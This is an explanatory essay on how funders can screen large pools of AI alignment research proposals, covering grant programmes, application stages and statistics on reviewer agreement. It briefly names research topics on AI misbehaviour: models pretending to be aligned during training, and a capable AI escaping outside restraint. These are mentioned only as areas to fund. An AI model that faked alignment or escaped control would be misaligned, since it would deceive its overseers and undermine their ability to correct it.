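# How to sort large pools of alignment research proposals

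## Why large pools of alignment proposals are hard to sort

AI alignment researchers study how to build and run AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. In *Our priority research areas*, a guide for grant applicants, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) divides the work into two problems. One, which researchers call control, is to stop an AI system from taking a dangerous action even when it tries to. The other is to design systems that never try. Researchers approach both problems in many ways, and the grants in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* illustrate the range. LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. Economists at Yale and MIT are working out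 what rules and incentives should surround deployed AI systems. Two Stanford researchers want to make the outcome of a training run easier to predict.

Governments, philanthropies, AI companies and individual donors pay for this work, and they often pool their money. The Alignment Project, the British-led fund behind those grants, is backed by public agencies in Canada and Australia, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project*). The largest philanthropic funder is Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Companies also give in kind. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service. Individual donors can use intermediaries such as *Lightcone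 Commons* (2026), a platform that recruits evaluators to recommend grants to donors who give at least $100,000 a year.

### Many proposals, few assessors

Open calls attract far more proposals than their organisers can study closely. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications and funded 60. The blog Astral Codex Ten, whose grant round takes proposals on many subjects besides AI, received 654 and funded 42. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) told the rejected applicants that some of them had great ideas, but that the evaluators could not investigate these deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them. FAR.AI, a research non-profit with $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give away, considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record. Its *Grantmaking* page gives limited evaluation capacity as the reason.

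If three reviewers each spent two hours on each of 800 proposals, the reading would take 4,800 hours, close to three years of full-time work for one person. Two hours is not long for a research plan outside the reviewer's specialty. Lightcone Commons pays evaluators 2% of the sums they recommend, so a $50,000 grant earns its evaluator $1,000, which apparently also has to cover the time spent on rejected proposals.

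Money, meanwhile, has become much less scarce. Transformer counted around $12 million of Open Philanthropy grants for technical alignment and oversight in 2024. In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker there, expected the organisation (now Coefficient Giving) to move about $1 billion in AI grants that year (lukeprog, 2026, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*). That figure also includes policy work and much else, and it may be too high. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* put Coefficient's total giving for 2026 at $2 billion, about half of it for global health charities, so $1 billion for AI would leave almost nothing for its other causes. Even if the true figure is much lower, the growth is large.

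More money may follow from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Its charitable fund held shares worth about $74 billion at the 23 November closing price, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). Employees have pledged an estimated $23 billion in stock, and the company's matching scheme would add roughly $53 billion, both at a slightly higher share price. The seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but they are not bound to do so and have not chosen recipients.

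Little of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, the founders face a lockup of up to a year, and the company has given no timetable for its fund. No one knows how much will go to alignment either. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, found anti-poverty and animal welfare groups preparing for the same donors. But the fund, the employees' pledges and the match were worth about $144 billion on 23 November, and even 1% of that would exceed everything Coefficient expected to spend on AI in 2026. The total also depends on one company's share price. TNW points out that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for checking AI systems, possibly when checking matters most.

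People disagree about whether the field has too few people to place such sums. lukeprog argues that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that when a good candidate turns the job down, the money usually sits in an account for another year. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), from a small team led by Matt Brooks, also identifies grantmakers' time as the bottleneck and adds that funders waste effort because each one builds the same picture of an applicant from scratch.

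Marcus Abramovitch, replying to lukeprog, estimated that about 1,400 people work full-time on AI safety and about 50 are full-time grantmakers. That is 28 people per grantmaker, which seems manageable, especially since many of them are in organisations whose grants only need renewing. A Coefficient grantmaker answered that the comparison should be with the number of people who could work in the field if somebody paid them, and that finding founders for new projects takes far longer than reading applications. The blogger Scott Alexander made a different argument. He named five organisations that he thought could put an extra $10 million to good use, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder in the field, hires temporary evaluators who allocate millions after a month or two of study.

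Much of this argument depends on how deeply a funder should investigate before it pays. The shortage of experienced staff looks hard to deny, especially for unsolicited proposals. Coefficient, which lukeprog says has more experienced staff than anyone else, closed one of its open calls so that those staff could spend their time creating new projects.

### What sets alignment apart from other sciences

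Every science funder has some of these problems. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024), in *Designing Scientific Grants*, point out that it is typically impossible to define the value of research in advance. Applicants may also know more than the funder about the quality of their own ideas, and they want the money whether or not theirs is the best use of it. When success is easy to define, a funder can offer a prize instead of a grant. The Wolfskehl Prize, announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, went to Andrew Wiles in 1997 after mathematicians had accepted his proof as complete. Alignment as a whole has no agreed result of this kind that a prize could reward.

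Researchers do not agree on which problem to work on. Someone who expects a sufficiently capable AI to escape any outside restraint will see little point in control research, while someone who doubts that anyone can verify an AI's motives may think only control research is worthwhile. Others would rather spend the money on slowing AI development. Funders also disagree. For example, lukeprog told Alexander that private information made him doubt some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's choices, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made them. Two reviewers can therefore give a proposal opposite scores without either having misread it. Averaging the scores does not help much, because it produces a middling score that neither reviewer agrees with.

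Funders who want to learn from past decisions get the most important feedback last. Carnehl and colleagues note that the value of basic research may show only much later. Alignment has the added problem that methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, as UK AISI warns. A technique can therefore pass every test its inventors run during the grant and still fail on the systems it was meant for.

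Some projects could also do harm. In most fields a bad grant usually just wastes money, but an alignment grant can leave the world worse off if it speeds up AI capabilities more than it improves safety. The Stanford project on predictable training aims to make models easier to steer, but the team will also test whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance. A better training method would be useful to every company that trains models, though the safety benefit may well be larger. UK AISI presents the project as safety research and doesn't raise this concern.

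Thinking Machines describes a similar problem in cybersecurity, where skill at finding software flaws helps both the defenders who patch them and the attackers who exploit them. The company hopes that some skills, such as detection, favour defenders enough for researchers to train them selectively. Proposals are hard to score because technically excellent work may not be beneficial, and a more competent team makes a project worse if its direction is wrong.

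### Measuring how well a method sorts

Comparing methods takes a few statistical terms. *Reliability* is how far two independent assessments of the same proposal agree. Researchers often measure it with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals and not from reviewers or chance:

ICC = variance between proposals ÷ total variance of the scores

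If differences between proposals contribute a variance of 1, and reviewers' habits and chance contribute 3, the ICC is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. An ICC of 1 would mean that a proposal's score doesn't depend on who reads it.

*Predictive validity* is the correlation between a proposal's score and the value of the resulting research. It cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, so a score with a reliability of 0.25 can have a correlation with value of at most 0.5. High reliability does not guarantee high validity. If reviewers all favour famous universities, they will agree with one another, but their scores may still not predict the research's value.

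Nobody can observe the value of research directly, so studies of validity use a *proxy outcome*, a measurable event such as a citation or adoption by a laboratory that stands in for value. This can make a method look more accurate than it is. Suppose that scores correlate at 0.3 with citations, and citations correlate at 0.5 with real value. If the scores contain no information about value beyond what citations capture, they correlate with value at only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

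*Selection gain* is how much better the chosen proposals are, on average, than the whole pool. If scores and values both follow normal distributions, with a straight-line relation between them, then:

selection gain = selection intensity × predictive validity × standard deviation of proposal value

Selection intensity is how many standard deviations the chosen proposals' average score is above the pool's average. It depends only on the fraction of proposals chosen. Validity is the share of that lead that carries over from scores to value, and the standard deviation of value converts the result into the funder's units.

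A funder that makes 60 grants from 800 proposals accepts 7.5% of them. The cutoff is then 1.44 standard deviations above the average score, and the proposals beyond it average about 1.89 standard deviations above. With a validity of 0.3, the gain is 1.89 × 0.3, or about 0.57 standard deviations of value, which puts a typical funded proposal ahead of roughly 72% of the pool. With perfect foresight, the gain would be the full 1.89, which would put it ahead of about 97%. The last column below applies the same assumptions to the best 1% of the pool.

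| Predictive validity | Selection gain (standard deviations) | Expected number of the 8 best proposals funded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (pure chance) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.28 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 3.6 |
| 1 (perfect foresight) | 1.89 | 8 |

Attracting more applicants helps only a little. If the pool doubled to 1,600 and the funder still made 60 grants, the gain at a validity of 0.3 would rise from 0.57 to about 0.65. Raising validity from 0.3 to 0.35 would increase the gain by as much, without adding 800 proposals to read.

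Assuming a normal distribution may also understate the losses. Under that assumption, the best proposals are only moderately better than the rest, but in research a few projects may account for most of the value. Missing one of those would then lose much more value than the average gain suggests. At a validity of 0.3, the funder selects about two of the eight best proposals. If those eight held half of the pool's total value, missing the other six would lose more than a third of the total.

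## Setting the goal and making the first cut

Some of those eight proposals may be gone before anyone reads a full application. A funder first decides which topics to invite, who may apply, how much they must write and what counts as a pass. Each of these decisions removes projects, and the funder's statistics don't include the ones that people never submit.

### A list of priorities or an open call

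Alignment funders often mix the two. The Alignment Project asked applicants to choose one of its priority areas but stayed open to other topics relevant to AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025), with about $40 million to spend, listed 21 research areas. It starred its favourites, such as experiments on models that pretend to be aligned during training, and put daggers on three topics with a high bar, including entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It advised applicants with a choice to avoid the daggered topics. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list favoured areas its own evaluators knew. That makes sense when evaluators are scarce, because people can judge familiar work faster, but a good idea may be left off the list only because nobody on the staff works on it.

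A funder can also ask outsiders what to prioritise. For *Expert Survey*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security. Only 53 did so, each rating the importance and tractability of areas they knew from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its core problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing over $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. An area's "promise" was its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

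Research on forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow came first, with 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, but only three people had rated its importance. If one of them had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have dropped to sixth. The most widely rated area, finding abilities that a model hides or that nobody has measured, had 16 raters, so its score is more trustworthy. Respondents may also have favoured their own specialties. Of the 53, 52 gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both questions, and O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias because the answers were anonymous.

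The wording of the questions also affects the ranking. Eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, scored 4.25 for importance but 3.25 for tractability. A funder willing to wait ten years might rank it much higher.

Even a perfect ranking of areas would not rank proposals. Survey respondents judged what $10 million would do for a whole area, while a reviewer has to judge what one team would do with a much smaller sum. If area explained a fifth of the variation in value between proposals, any proposal in the top tenth of an area one standard deviation below average would still beat the average proposal in an area one standard deviation above. Risks also vary within areas. One respondent worried that work in the top-ranked area could also advance dangerous capabilities, but whether it does depends largely on the team's plans. Area ratings can help a funder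 write a call for proposals and recruit reviewers, but they are a poor substitute for reading the proposals.

### The Alignment Project from call to grant

The Alignment Project took applications from 30 July to 10 September 2025. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with a university, non-profit or company for the length of the grant, so most PhD students could join a team but not lead one. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) offered to help independent researchers find a host. Anyone could submit several distinct proposals, with no limit per institution.

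Each applicant began with an *expression of interest*, a short first application that decides who may submit a full proposal. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words on the problem and how to solve it, 500 on deliverables and timeline, and 200 on the budget. Applicants also listed up to five earlier pieces of relevant work. Research sponsors, the experts who would later help the shortlisted teams, then judged each application on five criteria:

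- **Relevance:** the project fits the fund's aims.
- **Feasibility:** the plan can work within its time and budget.
- **Innovation:** the work goes beyond small improvements.
- **Actionability:** the project has clear outputs that others can use.
- **Capacity:** the team and its resources are likely to deliver.

Applications had to pass all five criteria, so even a small error rate on each can reject many good proposals. If a reader correctly passes a good proposal on each criterion 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, the proposal passes all five only 59% of the time. The real loss is probably smaller, because a reader who likes a proposal will tend to pass it on every criterion, and because UK AISI told applicants that it would judge first applications holistically.

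The Alignment Project planned to send out the results on 17 September, five working days after the deadline. The 800-plus applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If ten sponsors had split 800 applications evenly, with one reader each, each reader would have had half an hour per application, working eight hours a day without a break. UK AISI's *Grants* page listed two to four weeks for the first stage of its Challenge Fund, which makes grants of up to £200,000. The Alignment Project's timetable may have slipped. Decisions were due by 19 November, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates the first awards to 20 February 2026.

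The sponsors shortlisted 101 applications. Each team then had about four weeks to work with a sponsor on its plan, budget and explanation of how the research would make AI safer. UK AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called advocacy bias. Independent experts assessed the full proposals, and a board chose the final 60.

| | First applications | Full proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
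| Assessed | 800 | 101 |
| Passed | 101 | 60 |
| Share cut | 87% | 41% |
| Share of all 740 rejections | 94% | 6% |
| Time planned for assessment | 1 week | 3 to 5 weeks |

### Where good proposals get lost

The final panel can choose only from the proposals that pass the first stage. If the first stage has a predictive validity of 0.3, and distributions are normal as before, about three of the eight best proposals would reach the shortlist. A final panel that picked 60 of the 101 shortlisted proposals at random would lose about one of those three. A perfect panel would lose none, but the other five would already have been cut. Raising the first stage's predictive validity to 0.5 would put almost five of the eight on the shortlist. An extra hour of expert reading may therefore do more good at the first stage than at the final panel, provided that it makes the judgements more accurate.

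The choice of criteria can also help. Sponsors helped shortlisted teams improve their plans and budgets, but weaknesses in either could get an application rejected before the team received any help. First readers could concentrate on what four weeks of advice will not change much, such as whether the idea is good and the team is capable. *Ignore the Writing* (2026), a proposal for reforming the review of scientific papers, would have people read only a 1,500-word brief and judge whether the work is worth pursuing, whether the approach is convincing and whether the likely gains justify the effort. First readers could answer much the same questions from a 1,200-word application.

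Mistakes at this stage were hard to reverse. Rejected applicants received no individual feedback. They could revise their proposals for a later round, but UK AISI now considers a similar programme unlikely in 2026. The fund grew from £15 million at launch to £27 million when it announced the awards. Any money that arrived after shortlisting could go only to the 101 shortlisted teams, unless UK AISI went back to the rejected applications. A funder that expects its budget to grow should keep a ranked reserve list.

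### Shorter, softer and closed first steps

Open Philanthropy asked applicants for only 300 words, which is enough to describe an idea but leaves little room for a plan, so the evaluator has to rely heavily on the topic and the applicant's record. It aimed to reply within two weeks and encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure they would accept a grant. For small grants, some further information and a short video call would usually be enough to decide. Some applicants were told to "revise and resubmit", which gave borderline ideas a second chance.

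The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, uses concept papers of up to three pages. The programme director and at least one outside reviewer read each paper that is within scope, then either encourage the applicant to submit a full proposal or advise against it (ARIA, 2024). Applicants make the final decision, so someone who knows that the reviewers have misjudged the idea can go ahead anyway, but must write a full proposal that may fail.

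ARIA also expects proposals to "spike", meaning that they can be strong on some criteria and weak on others. If a few unusual projects account for most of the value, this seems a better rule than requiring a pass on every criterion. But it leaves more to the programme director's judgement.

FAR.AI's nomination-only route needs the least reading because the nominators make the first cut. But they can only nominate people they have heard of, and the funder has no list of the people nobody nominated, so it can't estimate how many good candidates it missed. The four grants listed on FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* page all went to researchers at universities, three in the US and one in Switzerland, though four grants are too few to show a pattern. FAR.AI planned to add public calls.

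### What applications cost

Applicants do much of the work in a funding competition. Schweiger (2023), in *Can't We Do Better?*, surveyed energy researchers and companies in Austria and found that a new proposal took about 50 working days. Roughly one in six succeeded, so applicants spent 300 person-days for every funded project. Earlier surveys that Schweiger cites found 38 days for Australian medical proposals and 22 for proposals by psychologists and astronomers. All these figures depend on applicants' memories. Short forms take much less time. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, applicants to an Australian health scheme needed about seven days for a 1,200-word form, the same length as the Alignment Project's three statements.

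If all 800 Alignment Project applicants had written full proposals at 38 days each, they would have spent 30,400 days, or about 507 per grant. With seven days for each first application and 38 for each of the 101 full proposals, the total falls to 9,438 days, or about 157 per grant. The saving may be smaller now that language models can draft much of the text.

Funders also save when applications have two stages. *Assessing health research grant applications* (Morgan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) studied a programme of Britain's National Institute for Health Research that replaced its single full application with an outline followed by a full proposal, comparing eight funding rounds under each system.

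| Average per round | One stage | Two stages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 114 | 136 |
| External peer reviews | 423 | 208 |
| Cost of assessment | £148,908 | £105,342 |
| Cost per application | £1,306 | £775 |
| Days until the final decision | 274 | 348 |

Almost half of the saving came from running eight regional panels instead of ten, and the programme already had more panels than it needed. Morgan and colleagues argue that cutting two would have been too risky without the new process. Compared with the old system, successful applicants waited 74 days longer, but people rejected on their outlines heard 79 days sooner.

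Short forms also attract more applications. When France's national research agency introduced pre-proposals in 2014, applications rose by more than 50%, according to *Science policies*. A funder that halves its reading time per application but receives 50% more applications reduces its total reading time by only a quarter. The European Research Council asks for a short and a long version together, which avoids a second round of writing but saves applicants no work.

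### Whether short applications pick the same winners

The British comparison gives a rough idea of how well outlines predict the scores of full proposals. Peer reviewers gave full proposals an average of 6.46 out of 10 under the old system and 6.82 under the new one, a rise of about 0.3 standard deviations. The panels had invited the best 38% of outlines, whose outline scores should average about one standard deviation above the pool's. If selection alone caused the rise, the formula for selection gain gives a correlation of only about 0.3 between outline scores and later peer review scores.

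This estimate is crude. Morgan and colleagues think the rise may come from applicants improving their proposals after feedback, which would mean the correlation was lower than estimated. It was higher if the easier form attracted weaker applicants. The researchers also warn that panels working without outside reviews may score cautiously and bunch their marks in the middle, so strong outlines miss the cut. Nobody asked the rejected applicants for full proposals, so the study cannot show how often that happened.

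Short applications may work better when the first cut is less severe. Norway's Dam Foundation replaced a ten-page application with a two-page one, followed by ten pages for those who passed. Seeber's *Study of Norwegian funder shows screening two-page proposals benefits both applicants and reviewers* compared 593 long proposals under the old system with 668 short and 184 long ones under the new. Seeber argues that the short version lets reviewers quickly separate the "possibly" from the "definitely not". The foundation kept more than a quarter of its short proposals, while the Alignment Project kept one in eight. Keeping so few requires separating good proposals from very good ones, and 1,200 words may not be enough for that.

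### Limits on applications

Writing a proposal used to take enough work to discourage people from sending dozens, but software is removing that obstacle. *FundingClaw* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that writes proposals for China's main science foundation. A notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, cites evidence that AI tools enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications.

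The US National Institutes of Health responded with a limit of six applications per lead researcher per year, starting with the 25 September 2025 deadline. NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025) also ruled out applications that AI had substantially written. The limit protects against a surge in applications but hardly reduces the normal workload, since only 1.3% of applicants had exceeded six in 2024. Even if those people had averaged ten applications each and everyone else had sent only one, the limit would have removed less than 5% of applications. NIH's *Feedback Sought* (2026) consulted on a separate cap on how many grants a researcher can hold at once, which would mainly spread the money more widely.

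Limiting applications per institution would shrink the pool much more. If the Alignment Project had allowed only one application from each of its 466 institutions, it would have had about 334 fewer to read, a reduction of 42%. But each institution would then have chosen which application to submit, probably with less knowledge of alignment than the sponsors had. Limiting each person to one or two applications seems safer for a small field, because it makes applicants choose their own best ideas.

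### Checking the rejected applications

A funder can find out what its first cut is missing by sending a random sample of rejected applications to full review. With the Alignment Project's numbers, it might draw 40 of the 699 rejected applications and invite those teams to write full proposals, with the same time and help as the 101 shortlisted teams. It would mix the two sets of proposals without telling the panel which were which. It should set aside money for any of the 40 that succeed, since otherwise it would be asking people to spend weeks on proposals that could not win.

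The panel funded 59% of the shortlist. If it judged about the same share of the sample good enough to fund, the first cut would have been no better than chance. If it instead approved two of the 40, that would suggest about 35 missed proposals among the 699, but with such a small sample the true number could be anywhere from about 5 to more than 100. Even if it approved none of the 40, there could still be about 60 missed proposals, as many as the number of grants the fund made. A funder can find more errors for the same money by drawing half of the sample from applications just below the cutoff, but it then needs to weight the two groups by their size when it estimates the total.

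Reviewing 40 extra proposals would take 480 hours if each received four three-hour reviews, roughly the British health programme's figures. If each proposal took 38 days to write, the teams would spend about 1,520 days writing. A quicker check is to have a second sponsor reread a sample of the short applications without knowing the first verdict. This shows how often two readers disagree, but it will miss good ideas that both reject. A full review may also miss some of those, especially if the panel shares the sponsors' views about which research matters.

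## Expert panels: how far reviewers agree

Proposals that pass the first screening usually go to a panel of experts. If another panel of equally good experts would have chosen different projects, the result depends partly on who happened to be available. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from medical and general science funding, but a machine learning conference has tested it directly twice.

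### How a panel works

The US funder NIH runs one of the best-studied panel systems. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, describe the procedure:

1. An official assigns each application to three reviewers whose expertise fits it.
2. Each reviewer works alone, writes a critique and scores the application from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), both overall and on five criteria: significance, investigator, innovation, approach and environment.
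3. The official averages the three overall scores. The weaker half of the applications drops out without discussion.
4. At the meeting, the three reviewers state their scores and explain them. The whole panel then discusses the application, and the three announce final scores.
5. The other members score privately, normally within the range the three have set. The average of all the scores, multiplied by ten, goes to the officials who decide on funding.

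When a panel of 12 scores a proposal, only the three assigned reviewers have read it closely. The other nine members add little independent information. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* (Schmaling and Gallo, 2024) reports that their scores differ from those of the assigned reviewers by an average of 0.06 points.

Pier and colleagues recreated this process with 42 experienced reviewers, paying each $500 to review six applications. Three reviews of an application therefore cost $250, excluding travel. Discussion took about 15 minutes per application, or three person-hours for a panel of 12, which would be enough time for another careful review.

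### Why two reviewers differ

Suppose one reviewer gives a proposal 3 out of 7 and another gives it 6. The first reviewer may score everything low. Or the two may give the same scores on average but disagree about this proposal. Or the first reviewer might have given it a 5 on another day. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors call these three sources of disagreement level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise.

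A funder can correct for harshness by comparing each reviewer's average with everyone else's. This doesn't correct pattern noise, which is probably the bigger problem in alignment. For example, a reviewer who thinks control research is pointless may score it low and theoretical work high, and still have an ordinary average.

To measure how much reviewers' scores change over time, Schmaling and Gallo asked 605 experienced reviewers to score short summaries of invented proposals, and 83 of them scored the same summaries again two weeks later. For an outstanding proposal, the ICC between the first and second overall scores was 0.61. Since everyone scored the same text, this means about 61% of the variation between reviewers persisted after two weeks. For a proposal with a risky scientific approach, the ICC was zero, though only 26 people rescored it. Reviewers may score more consistently when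 they read full proposals instead of summaries.

### Evidence from four Norwegian funders

Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. After removing incomplete records and applications without comparable reviews, they analysed 89,284 reviews by 3,974 people, all using a scale from 1 to 7.

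| Funder | Reviews per application | ICC of one reviewer | ICC of the average score | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer Society | 4.7 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |
| Kavli Trust | 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Research Council | 3.5 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Foundation Dam | 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |

The two ICC columns describe the same scores. The first applies when a single reviewer decides, and the second applies when the funder averages several reviewers' scores. A critic who cites a reliability of 0.25 and a funder who cites 0.6 may both be right, so it helps to check which figure a study reports. The last column uses 0.75 because researchers commonly treat it as the threshold for good reliability.

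On average, a reviewer's score was 0.57 points from the mean for that application. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in the size of this gap, and differences between applications for 24.1%. Another 55.2% remained unexplained by any grouping they could model. These percentages describe variation in the size of the disagreements, not in the scores themselves. Harshness also mattered little in a more direct test. Adjusting for every reviewer's leniency or strictness reduced the average gap by only 0.009 points, or 1.5%.

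Hand-picked outside experts disagreed 15% more than other reviewers, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite. These experts may have received the hardest applications, or they may have known enough to see problems that others missed. Reviewers with more responsibility for an application disagreed 6% less. An alignment funder that recruits specialists should therefore not expect more agreement, but giving them more time may help a little.

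### What averaging can achieve

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of several reviewers, when *r* is the ICC of one reviewer and *k* is the number of reviewers:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

*Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reports a single-reviewer intraclass correlation of 0.26 across 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. The average of three reviewers' ratings would have a reliability of 3 × 0.26 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.26) = 0.51. Eight reviewers would reach 0.74, so it would take nine to pass 0.75.

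The table below adds the highest predictive validity that each reliability allows (the square root of the reliability) and the time needed to read 800 proposals at two hours per review.

| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of the average | Highest possible validity | Reading time (hours) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1,600 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 3,200 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 4,800 |
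| 5 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 8,000 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 14,400 |

Most of the improvement comes from the first few reviewers. If three reviewers give a validity of 0.3, nine would raise it to about 0.37, and the selection gain from funding 60 of 800 proposals would rise from 0.57 to 0.69 standard deviations. The extra reviews would take 9,600 hours of expert reading, close to six years of full-time work. The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent errors, and adding reviewers does not correct a bias they all share.

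### Are the lowest figures misleading?

Some NIH studies found far less agreement. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 cancer research applications and found an ICC of zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. One of the researchers said in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018) that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses. That sounds like a difference in harshness, so the Norwegian finding that harshness hardly matters may not hold everywhere.

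In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. They estimated a reliability of 0.2 for three reviewers, which implies about 0.08 for one, and calculated that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, replied that Pier's team had studied only strong proposals. Leaving out weak proposals shrinks the differences between proposals, which lowers the ICC even if reviewers are as careful as before. If proposals contribute a variance of 1 and reviewers contribute 2, the ICC is 1 ÷ 3, or 0.33. If the proposals are more alike and contribute only 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.25 ÷ 2.25, or 0.11. A milder case appears in the Norwegian data, where reviewers at Foundation Dam had the smallest average gap of the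 four funders but also the lowest ICC, because the funder's scores varied so little.

Erosheva and colleagues then looked at complete ranges of applications. In a sample of 2,076 NIH applications, the ICC was 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for three. In 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. In both sets, the estimate fell to zero once they had dropped the worst-scoring 30% or so of applications. They also showed that with two or three reviews per proposal, the usual statistical method can estimate the ICC as exactly zero when its true value is higher.

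The reply is right about the direction of the effect but probably explains only part of the gap. Erosheva and colleagues selected the best proposals using the same scores that they then tested for agreement. Choosing proposals this way makes their average scores more alike, which lowers the ICC more than selection by a separate panel would. If a separate panel with a reliability of 0.61 had picked the top 18%, roughly the range Erosheva and colleagues attribute to Pier's sample, the single-reviewer ICC would fall from 0.34 to about 0.21, assuming normal distributions. That is still above Pier's interval. Only a much more reliable selection could bring it below 0.14. Nine of the 25 applications were versions that NIH had rejected, so the sample was less select than its label suggests.

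Forscher's study is harder to dismiss because half of its proposals were rejected first versions, with much worse NIH scores on average than the funded half. But all 48 projects eventually won funding, so the weakest applications were missing. The researchers also replaced the applicants' names with invented ones. NIH reviewers know who is applying, and some of their agreement may come from the applicants' reputations.

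Funders need different figures for the first cut and the final panel, which has a harder task because it sees only the shortlist. An ICC of 0.26 to 0.34 is a reasonable guess for one expert reading an unsorted pool. If the Alignment Project's first cut, from 800 applications to 101, had a reliability of 0.5, a single-reviewer ICC of 0.26 in the full pool would drop to about 0.17 on the shortlist. The combined scores of three reviewers would have a reliability of 0.38 on the shortlist, compared with 0.51 in the full pool.

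Reviewers may also be better at spotting bad proposals than at ranking good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed 81–82% of the time on whether poorer applications were good enough to fund, but only 33–35% of the time on the top ones. In Schmaling and Gallo's study, by contrast, reviewers agreed more on the stronger proposal, with 55% giving the same overall score to the outstanding one, compared with 29% for one with two weaknesses. But the outstanding proposal was a summary with no faults in it. Erosheva and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to compare the finalists directly, or using different reviewers at each stage, because people who score against the whole scale may not try to make fine distinctions at the top.

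### Two committees for the same papers

The closest evidence from machine learning comes from NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first experiment, revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

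| | 2014 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Split decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Split decisions expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

The correlation in the last row directly measures the reliability of an average score, so NeurIPS falls within the Norwegian range of 0.50 to 0.65. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of a single reviewer from the 2021 figure. The resulting ICC is about 0.26 if each committee had four reviewers, or 0.32 if it had three.

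Many of the split decisions involved borderline papers. When the organisers showed committee leaders the other committee's reviews, the leaders said in 48% of their responses that the paper could have gone either way. They stood by their own committee's decision in 45% and preferred the other committee's in 7%. But in 24 cases, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

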